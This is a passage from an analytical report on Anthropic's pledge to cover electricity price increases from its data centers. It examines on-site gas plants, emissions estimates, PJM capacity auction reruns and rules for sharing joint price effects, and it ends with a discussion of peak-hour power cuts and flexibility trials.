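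But many companies are doing this at once. Latitude Media reported that the research firm Cleanview estimated in October that developers had 110 GW of on-site gas projects underway, up from 20 GW the summer before. If they built all of it and ran it as hard, they would burn about 18 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly a sixth of US production.

How much that would add to bills depends on how strongly the gas price responds to demand. Suppose gas costs $4 and each 1% of extra demand raises its price by 2%. Anthropic's on-site plants would then add about 3 cents to the price of gas and up to 18 cents a month to the household's electricity bill. That is a small amount for one household, but across 130 million households it comes to about $275 million a year. Under the same assumptions, all 110 GW would add nearly $8 a month. Those figures are probably too high for the long run, because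 drillers produce more when prices rise and many of the projects will never open. In a region with full pipelines, the increase could be larger.

Even when gas is plentiful, pipelines may not have room to deliver it to the plant. The operator of a data center that can't tolerate interruptions will want firm capacity, a right to pipeline space that holds even on the coldest days. If the operator takes the last of the firm capacity, power plants without it have to bid for whatever space is left unused, burn oil or stop. Their higher costs raise the electricity price on days when it is already high. Marcellus Drilling News identifies pipeline capacity as Anthropic's main worry about gas. Latitude Media expects the company's demand for gas and pipeline space to push prices up further, when the war with Iran has already increased demand for US gas exports.

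Turbines are scarce too. When a data center developer outbids a utility for one, the utility waits longer or pays more, and its customers cover the difference. If a shortage raised the price of a utility's 1 GW plant by $500 per kilowatt, or $500 million, recovering that money over 20 years at 8% would add about $51 million a year to what customers pay. If the data center were in Texas and had never used the utility's grid, nothing on customers' bills would link the increase to it.

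Anthropic's headline promise covers these increases, but its offer to estimate and cover price effects applies only "where new generation isn't online". At an off-grid campus, the new generation is online from the first day. Anthropic could therefore meet all its detailed commitments at Hubbard even if its gas purchases raised bills slightly across the country.

Gas use also depends on the type of generator. Better Data Center Project found that simple turbines and engines make up 80% of the on-site capacity it attributes to Anthropic. These machines are quicker to install than a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity. But they burn nearly 30% more gas for the same output, at 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour instead of 7 million.

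### Emissions and Anthropic's energy mix

The February promise covers bills and does not require clean power, so a gas plant can satisfy it. Anthropic's choice of fuel has drawn separate criticism, especially around its public share offering in November, which raised about $81 billion. In *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, Worland (2026) wrote that the company is relying on gas for its data centers and saying little about the effect on the climate.

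Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's electricity use could cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. It listed the data centers where it could identify Anthropic's capacity, which total up to 9.6 GW, and worked out how much of their power would come from on-site plants and how much from the grid. It then multiplied the electricity the sites would use by an emissions rate. For grid power, it used the rate for marginal generators, the plants most likely to produce more when demand rises.

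The group estimates that 87% of the electricity will come from gas and 11% from coal. It counts no wind or solar from the grid, because those plants already produce all they can and Anthropic has no known contract for new ones in the United States. The resulting emissions rate is 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour, at least 35% above the US average. At that rate, the middle estimate corresponds to about 67 TWh a year, or 9.6 GW of capacity running at 80%. The low estimate corresponds to a little over half as much electricity, so most of the range comes from uncertainty about how heavily Anthropic will use its data centers.

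The rate looks plausible. Texas allows Amazon's Pecos County plant to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and at full output it would also produce about 67 TWh. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) reported that a handful of such projects would together emit more than 100 million tons a year.

Using marginal generators is the right way to estimate the emissions Anthropic's demand adds, at least in the short term. Over several years, higher prices will lead developers to build some wind and solar, which the method leaves out. At the average US emissions rate, the same 67 TWh would produce about 23 million tonnes. The total assumes all the identified sites open on time, but it omits at least 5.4 GW of contracted computing with no known location. The true figure could therefore be higher than the range if Anthropic uses all its capacity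 by 2028.

Better Data Center Project says Anthropic's emissions could exceed the combined 2025 electricity emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their total was about 33 million tonnes, so only the upper part of Anthropic's range exceeds it. The comparison is also unfair to Anthropic because the other companies' figures use average emissions rates for the grid. And if Google and Microsoft count electricity for computers that Anthropic rents from them, some emissions could be included in both totals.

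The advocacy group Climate Power attacked the generator deal the day after the Financial Times reported it. Its *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) is mainly about air pollution near power plants, which can cause asthma and heart disease, rather than carbon dioxide. The group said that when it began tracking data center pollution, Anthropic had been one of the cleaner companies, but that Anthropic now had a bigger footprint than SpaceX and xAI. It urged Anthropic to spend the money on clean power instead.

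The statement doesn't explain how the group's tracker assigns pollution to each company. The ranking could depend heavily on that method, because Anthropic rents computing capacity at Colossus and the pollution there could count against SpaceX, Anthropic or both. The concern about local health doesn't depend on the ranking. A household next to an on-site plant could have a stable electricity bill but worse air, and the promise wouldn't compensate it for the noise or pollution.

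Anthropic says on its infrastructure policy page that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power to its energy mix. But it warns in its prospectus that it may not be able to get enough clean energy in time, or may have to pay more for it, according to Latitude Media. The only renewable projects that Better Data Center Project could link to the company are in Norway and Canada. They may well reduce emissions there, but they can't lower bills in Texas because they are on different grids.

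## Estimating and repaying the effect on market prices

Where new power plants aren't yet running, Anthropic has promised to "estimate and cover" the effect of its data centers on the price everyone pays for power. This is the hardest of its commitments to carry out, because no one can observe what the price would have been without the data centers, and reasonable estimates of the effect can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

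### What one data center can cost everyone else

The formula itself is short:

Cost to other customers = (price with the data center − price without it) × the amount they buy

Suppose a 1 GW data center raises the price in a capacity market from $250 to $260 per megawatt per day, and other customers buy 100,000 MW. Those customers pay an extra $365 million a year ($10 × 100,000 × 365). The data center's own capacity bill is about $95 million a year (1,000 × $260 × 365). It can pay that bill in full and still cost other customers nearly four times as much, because the 4% increase applies to all the capacity they buy.

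A small error in estimating what capacity would have cost without the data center greatly changes the estimated cost to others. If the estimate is $255 instead of $250, the cost to others falls by half, to about $183 million.

A price increase also does not immediately affect everything that others buy. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) explains that customers whose suppliers own power plants or have already signed contracts with them do not pay the auction price. If that were true of 30% of the 100,000 MW, the immediate cost would be about $256 million. The contracts protect customers only until they expire, since the plants' owners will want the higher price next time.

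Energy prices change throughout the day, so an analyst has to apply the formula to each hour and add up the results. A data center might raise the price by $30 per megawatt-hour on a freezing January evening and not at all on an April night. PJM's customers used about 820 million megawatt-hours in the year to June 2026, so an average increase of only 20 cents per megawatt-hour would have cost them about $164 million.

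Anthropic could probably afford such payments, but agreeing on the amount is difficult. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus costs about $38 billion per GW of capacity to build and equip, and $365 million is about 1% of that.

### Three ways to estimate the missing price

The most direct method is to rerun the auction without the data center's demand, using the offers that power plants made, and calculate a new price with the same software. The offers are confidential, so in practice only the market operator or its monitor can do this.

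A rerun assumes that power plants would have made the same offers without the data center, but they might not have. An owner who expected low prices might have closed an old coal plant, for example. The price without the data center would then have been higher than in the rerun, and the data center's effect smaller. PJM acknowledges this limit in its own rerun of the July 2026 auction without the price cap, saying it does not know how offers might have changed.

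Whoever reruns an auction also chooses which market rules to hold constant. After the monitor reran the auction for 2025/26 under various rules, PJM (2024) objected that the monitor had ignored some of its own recent recommendations. PJM wrote that under one alternative to the approved rules, the price would have reached the cap across the whole region.

A simulation replaces the real offers with a model of the power system. The analyst enters each plant's fuel cost and breakdown rate, the limits of the transmission lines and the demand in every hour, then runs the model with and without the data center. This method can estimate effects on energy prices as well as capacity prices, and it works in Texas, which has no capacity auction. For a monopoly utility, the analyst can run the utility's planning model both ways and compare the total cost the utility would recover from other customers.

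S&P Global (2026) used this method to test how a new PJM demand curve and load forecast would affect capacity prices. Together, they appear to lower the near-term price by about $38 per megawatt per day, with $5 coming from the new curve and $33 from a 3% cut in demand. Since 3% of PJM's capacity requirement is about 4.7 GW, the demand cut lowers the price by roughly $7 per gigawatt, so the $10 in the example above is the right order of magnitude. For 2040, an 8% increase in demand adds $104 per megawatt per day.

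However, S&P applied those changes to the same supply. By 2040 a price that high would surely have attracted some new plants. A simulation can include them, but its result then depends on the analyst's guess about how many would open and when. The party paying for the estimate will prefer a guess that many would open early.

A statistical comparison starts from the prices customers paid. The analyst collects prices for many places over many years, along with data center openings, fuel costs, weather and spending on the grid, and checks whether prices rose faster where data centers opened. All of this data can come from public records. The comparison can mislead because companies choose places with cheap, plentiful power, so data centers may appear to lower prices when low prices attracted them.

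The effect is also hard to estimate because a single market can cover many states. Every part of PJM paid the same capacity price, $325, in the July 2026 auction. A county with 50 data centers therefore paid the same price as a county with none, and comparing them would show no effect, even if data centers had greatly raised the price in both.

Statistical methods also can't detect a price effect as small as that of one company's site. The $365 million in the example is about 45 cents per megawatt-hour when spread over all of PJM's electricity use. PJM's monthly average wholesale cost ranged from $75 to $191 per megawatt-hour in the year to June 2026, and the price change from a cold week would be enough to hide the data center's effect.

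For a site in a region with a capacity auction, the best estimate would combine a rerun of the auction with a simulation of energy prices. Anthropic would need the market monitor's cooperation, or at least access to its results. Statistical work is more useful for checking whether the other two methods give believable totals for all data centers together.

### What the reruns of PJM's auctions found

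Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, has rerun the last four main capacity auctions without data centers. In its July 2026 rerun, it attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion across all four auctions. The table also uses the monitor's earlier results, as reported by RTO Insider for 2025/26 and Utility Dive for 2027/28. The 2026/27 figure is the $23.1 billion total for the first three auctions in Monitoring Analytics (2026), minus the figures for the other two years.

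| Year of supply, starting in June | Data center demand in the forecast | Part above existing data center demand | Total auction cost | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
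| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Forecast data center demand nearly tripled, but its measured effect fell by a third, probably because the auction price is capped. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it. The cap has applied to the last three auctions, and PJM (2026) says it set the cap in coordination with the region's governors and federal regulators.

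When PJM reran the auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 across most of the region and the total cost was $29.7 billion. Based on the monitor's figures, the auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centers. If the cap would not have changed that cost, data centers would have added roughly $19.6 billion in an uncapped auction, three times the official estimate.

So the cap greatly reduces what a company like Anthropic would owe. Other customers also save money, but they get less reliable power, and a promise to cover price increases doesn't compensate them for the higher risk of blackouts. The auction bought 6,831 MW less than PJM's reliability target, leaving reserves below 15% when PJM wants 20%.

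The monitor's totals include whatever data centers pay for their own capacity, so they are not the same as the cost to other customers. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) describes $23 billion as capacity costs that data centers have imposed on existing customers, but that sum is the whole increase in auction revenue.

If all 21,470 MW of data centers are running by 2028/29, they will pay about $2.4 billion for their own capacity at the auction price, and other customers will pay about $3.9 billion of the $6.3 billion increase. If many of the data centers never open, those data centers will pay nothing, and other customers will bear more of the increase.

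In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue instead that bills rose mainly because of the design of PJM's capacity auction. They spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and which plants to count toward it, and they estimate that errors in the model have cost PJM's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Most outsiders can't check the rebuilt model, which their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells to clients.

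PJM changed how it counts power plants' capacity at the same time as prices jumped, crediting many plants with less capacity from 2025/26. The generating capacity on offer fell from about 138,800 MW to 129,600 MW in one year, and PJM attributes part of the fall to the new method.

The monitor and its critics could both be right, because a shortage can have more than one cause. Suppose the price is $100 with data centers under the old rules, $100 without data centers under the new rules, and $270 with both data centers and the new rules. Removing either one lowers the price by $170, so an analyst who studies only one will blame it for the whole $170.

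The monitor also expects that supply would have tightened anyway. In its analysis of the 2025/26 auction, quoted by the American Public Power Association, it mentions a "slower underlying dynamic" of ordinary demand growth. Still, the assumption of constant supply has been fairly realistic so far. Even at the maximum price, the July 2026 auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and expansions, less than half a percent of the capacity purchased. Lahvis and colleagues explain that uncertainty about data center demand and PJM's next rule changes makes new plants unappealing to investors.

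The reruns of PJM's capacity auctions are good evidence that data centers have raised prices there by a lot, but much weaker evidence for any specific amount. No one has published a rerun for Anthropic alone, and the sites that its promise most clearly covers are outside PJM, in Texas, New York and Louisiana. New York's grid operator could rerun its own capacity auctions, but estimating the effect on prices in Texas would require a simulation.

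### Why average rates can fall when market prices rise

Other research seems to contradict the monitor. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average inflation-adjusted prices generally fell where electricity use grew the most and rose where it shrank. The usual explanation is that utilities spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales.

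The dates explain much of the disagreement. PJM's capacity price stayed at or below $140 for every supply year from mid-2019 to mid-2025, and customers didn't start paying the first high price until June 2025. A comparison that ends in 2024 therefore can't include that increase.

The costs can also arrive before the savings. A data center helps pay for existing power lines only once it starts buying electricity, but it can raise the capacity price as soon as it enters the forecast. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion effect in the 2027/28 auction came from data centers not yet built. It also reports that PJM's average electricity use grew by only 2.2% in the first seven months of 2026. Spreading fixed costs over 2.2% more sales lowers them by about 2% per kilowatt-hour, too little to offset a large increase in capacity prices.

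The average electricity price can fall without helping households. Suppose a state sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours to households at 17.3 cents each and 10 billion to industry at 8.6 cents, for an average of about 13 cents. Data centers then buy another 5 billion at the industrial price. The average drops nearly 7%, to about 12.1 cents, although nobody's rate has changed. A study has to measure household rates separately to show whether households gained.

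At the other extreme, Bloomberg found in 2025 that wholesale electricity near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. This widely repeated figure is the largest increase Bloomberg found, not the average, and it is measured from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and wholesale power was unusually cheap. Fuel prices and congestion on power lines also changed over those five years, and data centers tend to cluster near cities, where the grid is often already congested.

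A 267% increase in the wholesale price of electricity raises household bills by a much smaller percentage. If the wholesale price went from $20 to $73.40 per megawatt-hour, the increase would be about 5.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that had been paying 13 cents in total would then pay about 41% more, provided its supplier passed on the whole increase. Bloomberg's finding is a good reason to look closely at these places, but it doesn't show how much of the increase data centers caused.

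Growth in electricity use lowered average rates in many states while the grid had spare capacity. But PJM later had almost no spare supply when forecasters predicted rapid growth, and its capacity price rose for everyone.

Anthropic therefore can't use a national average to calculate what it owes. A data center that covers the costs it creates in a region with spare generating capacity could add hundreds of millions of dollars to other customers' bills if it were in PJM.

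### Dividing an effect that several data centers cause together

Even a perfect estimate of how much all data centers raise prices would not show how much of the increase Anthropic caused. Suppose a market has a capacity price of $250 with no data centers. Adding one data center leaves the price at $250 because there is spare supply. A second of the same size raises it to $255, and a third raises it to $280, for a total increase of $30.

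If any one of the three left, the price would fall from $280 to $255, so each arguably causes a $25 increase. But those increases add up to $75, far more than the $30 that other customers lost. The table compares four ways to divide the increase.

| Rule | First to arrive | Second to arrive | Third to arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays what it added when it arrived | $0 | $5 | $25 | $30 |
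| Each pays as if it were the last in | $25 | $25 | $25 | $75 |
| Equal shares | $10 | $10 | $10 | $30 |
| Shapley shares | $10 | $10 | $10 | $30 |

If other customers account for 100,000 MW of demand, each dollar in the table equals $36.5 million a year. The third data center would owe $913 million a year under the last-in rule and $365 million under equal shares.

Charging by order of arrival collects the right total but gives a large advantage to whoever came first. The companies would also argue about whether arrival means signing a contract, entering the forecast or switching on. The last-in rule collects too much, but its $25 figure is how much the price would fall if one data center closed, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to allow one more.

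A data center's Shapley share, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average effect it would add across every possible order of arrival. Each of the three data centers comes first, second and third equally often, so its share is ($0 + $5 + $25) ÷ 3, or $10. The shares always add up to the joint effect, and claiming to have arrived early doesn't reduce anyone's share.

When the data centers differ in size, Shapley shares are no longer equal. Suppose one company owns two of the three data centers and another owns one. The larger company adds $5 if it arrives first and $30 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, $17.50. The smaller company adds nothing if it arrives first and $25 if it arrives second, so its share is $12.50. Dividing the $30 total by megawatts would give shares of $20 and $10. The larger company pays less under the Shapley method because its two sites are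 counted as one, which seems unjustified.

With dozens of sites, none of which dominates the market, Shapley shares are close to shares proportional to megawatts. Proportional shares are much easier to calculate and explain, so they are probably the best choice in PJM. If every forecast data center opened, other customers would pay $3.9 billion in 2028/29, or about $180 million for each gigawatt of data centers.

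The choice of rule matters more when the price is at the cap. PJM was 6,831 MW short in the July 2026 auction. Without one 1 GW data center, it would still have been nearly 6,000 MW short, and the price would almost certainly have stayed at $325. If Anthropic reran the auction without its own 1 GW site, it could correctly report that the site had no effect on the capacity price. Every other company could report the same about its own site, so none would pay, as can also happen with a regional power line that many data centers share.

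The same issue arises between old and new data centers in the monitor's figures for 2027/28. Existing data centers made up about 4,050 MW of the 17,071 MW of data center load in the forecast, or 24%. Removing the unbuilt ones cuts the auction's cost by $6.2 billion, which leaves the existing ones only $0.3 billion of the $6.5 billion total. Dividing the total by megawatts would give them about $1.5 billion. Part of the gap may be due to a price floor, which limits how far the price can fall when the auction is rerun. The seven buildings already running at New Carlisle would owe much less if existing data centers covered only the remainder than if the total were divided by megawatts.

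Anthropic promised to cover increases "from our data centers" but didn't say whether it would pay a share of the joint effect or estimate each site's effect separately. Paying a share fits the promise better, because if every AI company made the same promise and kept it, other customers would be fully repaid.

### Who should get the money

Anthropic's announcement refers to both "consumers" and "ratepayers". Households clearly qualify, and shops and factories pay the higher price too. Other AI companies' data centers also buy at that price, but it would be odd for Anthropic to repay a competitor for a shortage they caused together. If data centers bought 20,000 of the 100,000 MW in the example, leaving them out would reduce the payment from $365 million to $292 million.

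The affected area is usually much larger than the county around the data center. PJM serves about 67 million people, and all of its zones paid the same capacity price. If a local utility's customers buy 5% of the region's capacity, they bear about 5% of the cost. Paying them the whole sum would be popular near the site, but the customers who bore the other 95% would get nothing. Paying only the local customers' 5% would be worse, because Anthropic would then cover only that small share of the increase.

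Anthropic could just as easily get the payment period wrong, because PJM sets prices long before customers pay them. Its July 2026 auction set the price for June 2028 through May 2029. If Anthropic opened a new power plant in January 2029, customers would still be paying the 2026 auction price, so Anthropic's payments should continue at least until the end of that May.

A delay at the data center causes a similar problem. Suppose a site appears in the 2026 forecast with an opening date of June 2028, then opens two years late. Other customers will have paid for capacity to serve it before it opens. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company would repay a price increase caused by the forecast for a data center that wasn't yet operating.

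Once Anthropic knows whom it owes, the simplest way to pay is a credit on the electricity bill. In the $365 million example, a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month would receive only about $4 a year, so mailing checks would waste much of the money. A credit per kilowatt-hour costs little because utilities already include similar charges and credits on every bill.

The credit should come through the local distribution utility, which serves nearly everyone in its area. In states where households choose their supplier, a payment to suppliers might never reach customers on fixed-price contracts. State commissions would have to approve the credit, and a data center in PJM could require approval in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

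Anthropic could instead pay PJM, which would credit the companies that buy capacity for their customers. PJM already does something like this with certain old plants that it keeps open for reliability. It enters them in the auction at a price of zero and credits the revenue to the customers who pay for them. But PJM doesn't control retail bills, so it would depend on states to pass the refund on to retail customers. When it proposed a special auction to make up its capacity shortage, it similarly said that success depended on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

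### Whether benefits may cancel harms

Anthropic might reasonably ask for credit where its data centers lower other costs. Suppose a site pays its utility $50 million a year more than it costs to serve, and the utility uses the money to reduce other customers' rates. If the site also raises capacity costs by $365 million across the region, the net harm is $315 million.

Paying $315 million would not repay everyone, though. If the utility's customers buy 5% of the region's capacity, they lose about $18 million and gain $50 million, so they end up $32 million ahead. The region's other customers lose $347 million and gain nothing. It is fair to subtract benefits from harms for the same group of customers, but lower bills in Indiana do not repay households in New Jersey, so Anthropic would have to pay the other customers the full $347 million to keep its promise.

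Only electricity savings should count as benefits. Construction jobs and local taxes may be good reasons to welcome a data center, but the promise is about electricity prices. What Anthropic owes is harder to estimate for customers of a utility that owns power plants. Those plants earn more when the capacity price rises, and if regulators make the utility return the extra money to its customers, Anthropic owes them less.

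Most of the extra money goes to power plants that already exist. *For the First Time in History, PJM Auction Fails*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC, complains that nearly all of the added billions go to these plants. An economist might conclude that Anthropic's payment would correct a transfer from consumers to plant owners, not a loss to society. Buyers don't normally owe compensation for raising prices. For example, a family that pushes up house prices by moving to a popular town doesn't pay the neighbors for the increase.

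That is a fair argument against making such payments a general legal duty, but a weak excuse for Anthropic, which named this effect in its announcement and offered to cover it.

### What Anthropic has left open

Fast Company called the promise "short on details" in a February 2026 headline, which is listed in Global Energy Monitor's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026). The criticism is most justified for the commitment on market prices. Anthropic's announcement names no method or expert and doesn't specify the area or period that payments would cover, though the company says it will share updates as the work develops.

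Some vagueness was understandable in February, since the right method for estimating price effects depends on the site. But the same rule for dividing effects that Anthropic causes jointly with others can apply at every site, so Anthropic could have chosen one at the start. The choice would have been more convincing before anyone knew which rule would cost Anthropic the least.

For each site and year, a useful record would give the estimated price with and without data centers, the amount of electricity other customers bought, Anthropic's share, and the reason for that share. Someone other than Anthropic should choose the analyst, who should publish a range as well as a single figure. Utilities' filings would then have to show credits that add up to the amount owed. If the estimate was wrong, the next year's credit could correct for the error.

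The monitor would rather avoid the estimate. Joseph Bowring, its president, told Utility Dive that a similar pledge, which several technology companies made at the White House in March 2026, is impossible to meet under PJM's current rules. The monitor proposes taking new data centers out of the main auction. They would either sign 15-year contracts with new power plants or buy capacity from new plants in a separate auction, so their demand would no longer set the price that households pay.

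A company could still repay its share afterward, so "impossible" is a little strong. But a separate auction would be more reliable than an estimate the company itself pays for. It would also protect other customers if a data center never opened, because the owners of the data center and the power plant would bear that risk.

PJM has not adopted the monitor's plan. In November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that holding the auction as scheduled could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

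The monitor's plan would not remove every effect either, because data centers running by 1 June 2026 would stay in the main auction and continue to affect its price. These would include the first seven buildings at New Carlisle, so Anthropic would still need to estimate their effect if its promise covers the campus.

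## Cutting power use at peak hours

Capacity prices depend on expected demand at peak hours, so a data center can reduce its effect on other people's bills by using less power then. Anthropic said in February that it is investing in systems to do this.

### Why a few hours decide the cost

Utilities and grid operators need enough power plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, usually on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. Much of that equipment sits idle for the rest of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, found that average demand in 22 US grid areas was 53% of the peak. A new customer that runs at full power through the peak adds to what the region has to build, but one that cuts back in those hours can mostly use existing equipment and help pay for it.

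In PJM, the amount of capacity a supplier has to buy for a large customer, called the customer's capacity obligation, generally depends on how much power the customer used in the five highest-demand hours of the previous summer. A 1 GW data center that reliably cuts its use by 300 MW in those hours saves about $28 million a year at a capacity price of $260 per megawatt per day (300 × $260 × 365).

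Other customers could save more than the data center does. Suppose, as before, that a 1 GW site raises the capacity price by $10 and other customers buy 100,000 MW. If the effect is proportional, a site that counts as only 700 MW raises the price by $7, which saves the other customers about $110 million a year. But they save this only if PJM's forecast leaves out the 300 MW. An unplanned cut might prevent a blackout, but customers will already have paid for the capacity. When the auction price is at its cap, even a planned cut may reduce the shortage without lowering the price.

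Peak cuts also have little effect on energy prices during the rest of the year. A data center that reduces its power use for 60 hours still competes with households for electricity during the other 8,700.

### Ways to cut, and what they cost

Training is usually the easiest computing to interrupt, because an operator can save a run's progress and resume it later. The operator can also lower the chips' voltage or clock speed, which slows the work but typically cuts power use by a larger percentage than it cuts speed. Claude's responses are harder to delay because users are waiting for them. Smith and colleagues expect training to use only about 20% of AI servers' power by 2030, so a typical site could not cut its power use by 30% by pausing training alone.

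A company can send users' questions to a data center in another region, where the weather may be milder. This works if that site has spare chips, but if every site is full, the questions only displace other work.

Idle chips are expensive. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month at Colossus is about $1.7 million an hour, according to Cape Fear Advisors' figures. If that rent covers 1 GW, leaving 300 MW of chips idle wastes about $510,000 of it an hour.

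Batteries let the computers keep running. At $200 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to supply 300 MW for three hours would cost $180 million, or about $21 million a year over 15 years at 8% interest. That is less than the $28 million saving. Enough batteries for a ten-hour emergency would cost about $70 million a year, so the saving alone would not justify them.

Most data centers already have diesel generators for power failures. Running 300 MW of them for 50 hours a year would burn about a million gallons of fuel. US standards allow the common older class of engine to emit 6.4 grams of smog-forming gases per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the generators would emit 96 tonnes a year. This would relieve the grid, but people living nearby would breathe the exhaust, often on hot days when smog is already bad. Norris and colleagues list pollution concerns and regulatory restrictions among the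 reasons data centers have made little use of on-site power.

The costs in the table are rough and assume diesel at $4 a gallon.

| Method | Notice needed | How long it can last | Cost of cutting 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing computing | Under a minute to 15 minutes | Several hours, and up to 10 in one trial | Up to $510,000 an hour in rent for idle chips |
| Moving work to another region | Minutes for users' questions, longer for training | As long as the other site has room | Rent for the spare chips |
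| Batteries | Seconds | 3 hours at the size described above | $21 million a year |
| Diesel generators | About a minute | Until fuel or the air permit runs out | $84,000 an hour for fuel, plus local pollution |

### How much new demand the grid could take

Norris and colleagues asked how much constant new demand each of the 22 areas could serve without exceeding a peak it had already met. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and found the highest summer and winter peaks in each area. They then added new demand to every hour and counted whatever rose above the seasonal peak as a cut:

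Cut needed = existing demand + new demand − highest seasonal peak

Suppose an area's record peak is 100 GW and it gains 5 GW of data centers. When existing demand is 90 GW, the data centers can run at full power. At 97 GW they have to cut 2 GW, and at 100 GW they have to shut down or use their own power. The researchers increased the new demand until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity that demand would use in a year at full power.

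| Share of yearly use cut | US total | PJM | Texas | New York | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 6.5 GW | 3.2 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 10.0 GW | 4.0 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 14.7 GW | 4.8 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Even the lowest total is well above the 50 GW that Anthropic says US AI will need. This result has become a central argument for flexible data centers. Sivaram (2026) writes in *Data centers can be good citizens* that the existing grid has room for 100 GW if AI data centers are "just moderately flexible" when the grid is most strained. Sivaram runs Emerald AI, which sells software for cutting data centers' power use at those times.

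The study requires more than moderate cuts in some hours. In the 76 GW case, a 25% cut is enough in about 50 of the 85 hours. In about 12 of the 85, the data centers have to cut more than half their use, and when existing demand equals the old record, they have to cut all of it. The risk of blackouts is highest in those hours. Software that slows some of the computing would not be enough then, so the data centers would also need batteries or generators.

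The study doesn't account for the limits of transmission lines or how quickly power plants can change their output. A region could have enough plants and still be unable to deliver the electricity to a particular site. Norris and colleagues warn that for these reasons their totals are not an accurate estimate of how much demand the grid can add.

The paper also says its totals may be too low, because grid operators plan for reserves above the highest peak they have seen. That was a fair point about 2024, but PJM's latest auction fell short of its reliability target, so the extra room in its region has probably gone. The main finding still seems sound: the grid has a lot of unused capacity outside peak hours, and new customers can use it if they do cut their power use at the peak.

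### Trials and contracts

In May 2025, Emerald AI tested its software on 256 AI chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix. Coskun (2025) reports that the software cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while keeping the work within agreed performance limits, without batteries or hardware changes. The local utility's demand peaked at 6 p.m. that day. According to NVIDIA (2025), whose chips the trial used, the cluster took 15 minutes to reach the lower level and did not exceed its original power use afterward. A rush to catch up could create a second peak.

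A later trial near London cut power use faster. It ran for five days on 96 newer chips, according to NVIDIA. National Grid, a utility that took part, says the software cut demand by more than a third in under a minute, and by up to 40% in some tests. The software also followed requests for reductions lasting up to 10 hours. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) adds that the tests included the surge in demand at half-time in major football matches.

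These are good results from very small clusters. The Phoenix chips probably drew less than half a megawatt, and they ran jobs chosen to represent typical AI work. Customers' work at a 1 GW site may be harder to interrupt, and Norris and colleagues note that a very large site could disturb the local voltage if it cut its demand too quickly. A better test should come from a nearly 100 MW data center in Virginia, which Sivaram said in September would open later in 2026.

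Commercial contracts are already much larger than the trials. *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (Barnard, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cut its power use by up to 1 GW under contracts with five utilities. But less than a month before announcing this, Google told the grid operator for much of the Midwest that flexibility is finite and operators should use it sparingly, mainly in or just before emergencies. Tyler Norris, the Duke study's lead author, now works on energy markets at Google.

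One of Google's agreements to cut power use is with Indiana Michigan Power, which also serves the New Carlisle campus that Anthropic uses. The utility expects the cuts to help it avoid investing in new generation, according to E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*. The public filings black out the size of the cuts and what Google receives for them.

OpenAI has been more specific than Anthropic about where it will cut power use and by how much. Its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, will need about 3,200 MW, and the company has agreed to cut up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. Georgia Power (2026) says the agreement lasts 25 years and lets the utility reduce the power it delivers. AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center near Savannah is approved* (2026) reports that Georgia regulators approved the contract in August. Geman's *OpenAI pledges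 data center power cuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it wanted similar arrangements at other campuses it develops directly.

Ratepayer advocates like the idea but can't judge OpenAI's deal with Georgia Power. Capitol Beat's *OpenAI to build massive data center near Savannah* (2026) quotes Bob Sherrier of the Southern Environmental Law Center, who said in July that "there are no details". NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* quotes a Sierra Club organizer's complaint that the utility "cannot redact entire contracts". Outsiders can't tell how many power plants the 1,000 MW will replace without knowing the number of hours of cuts and the penalty for refusing them.

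### Rules that require cuts

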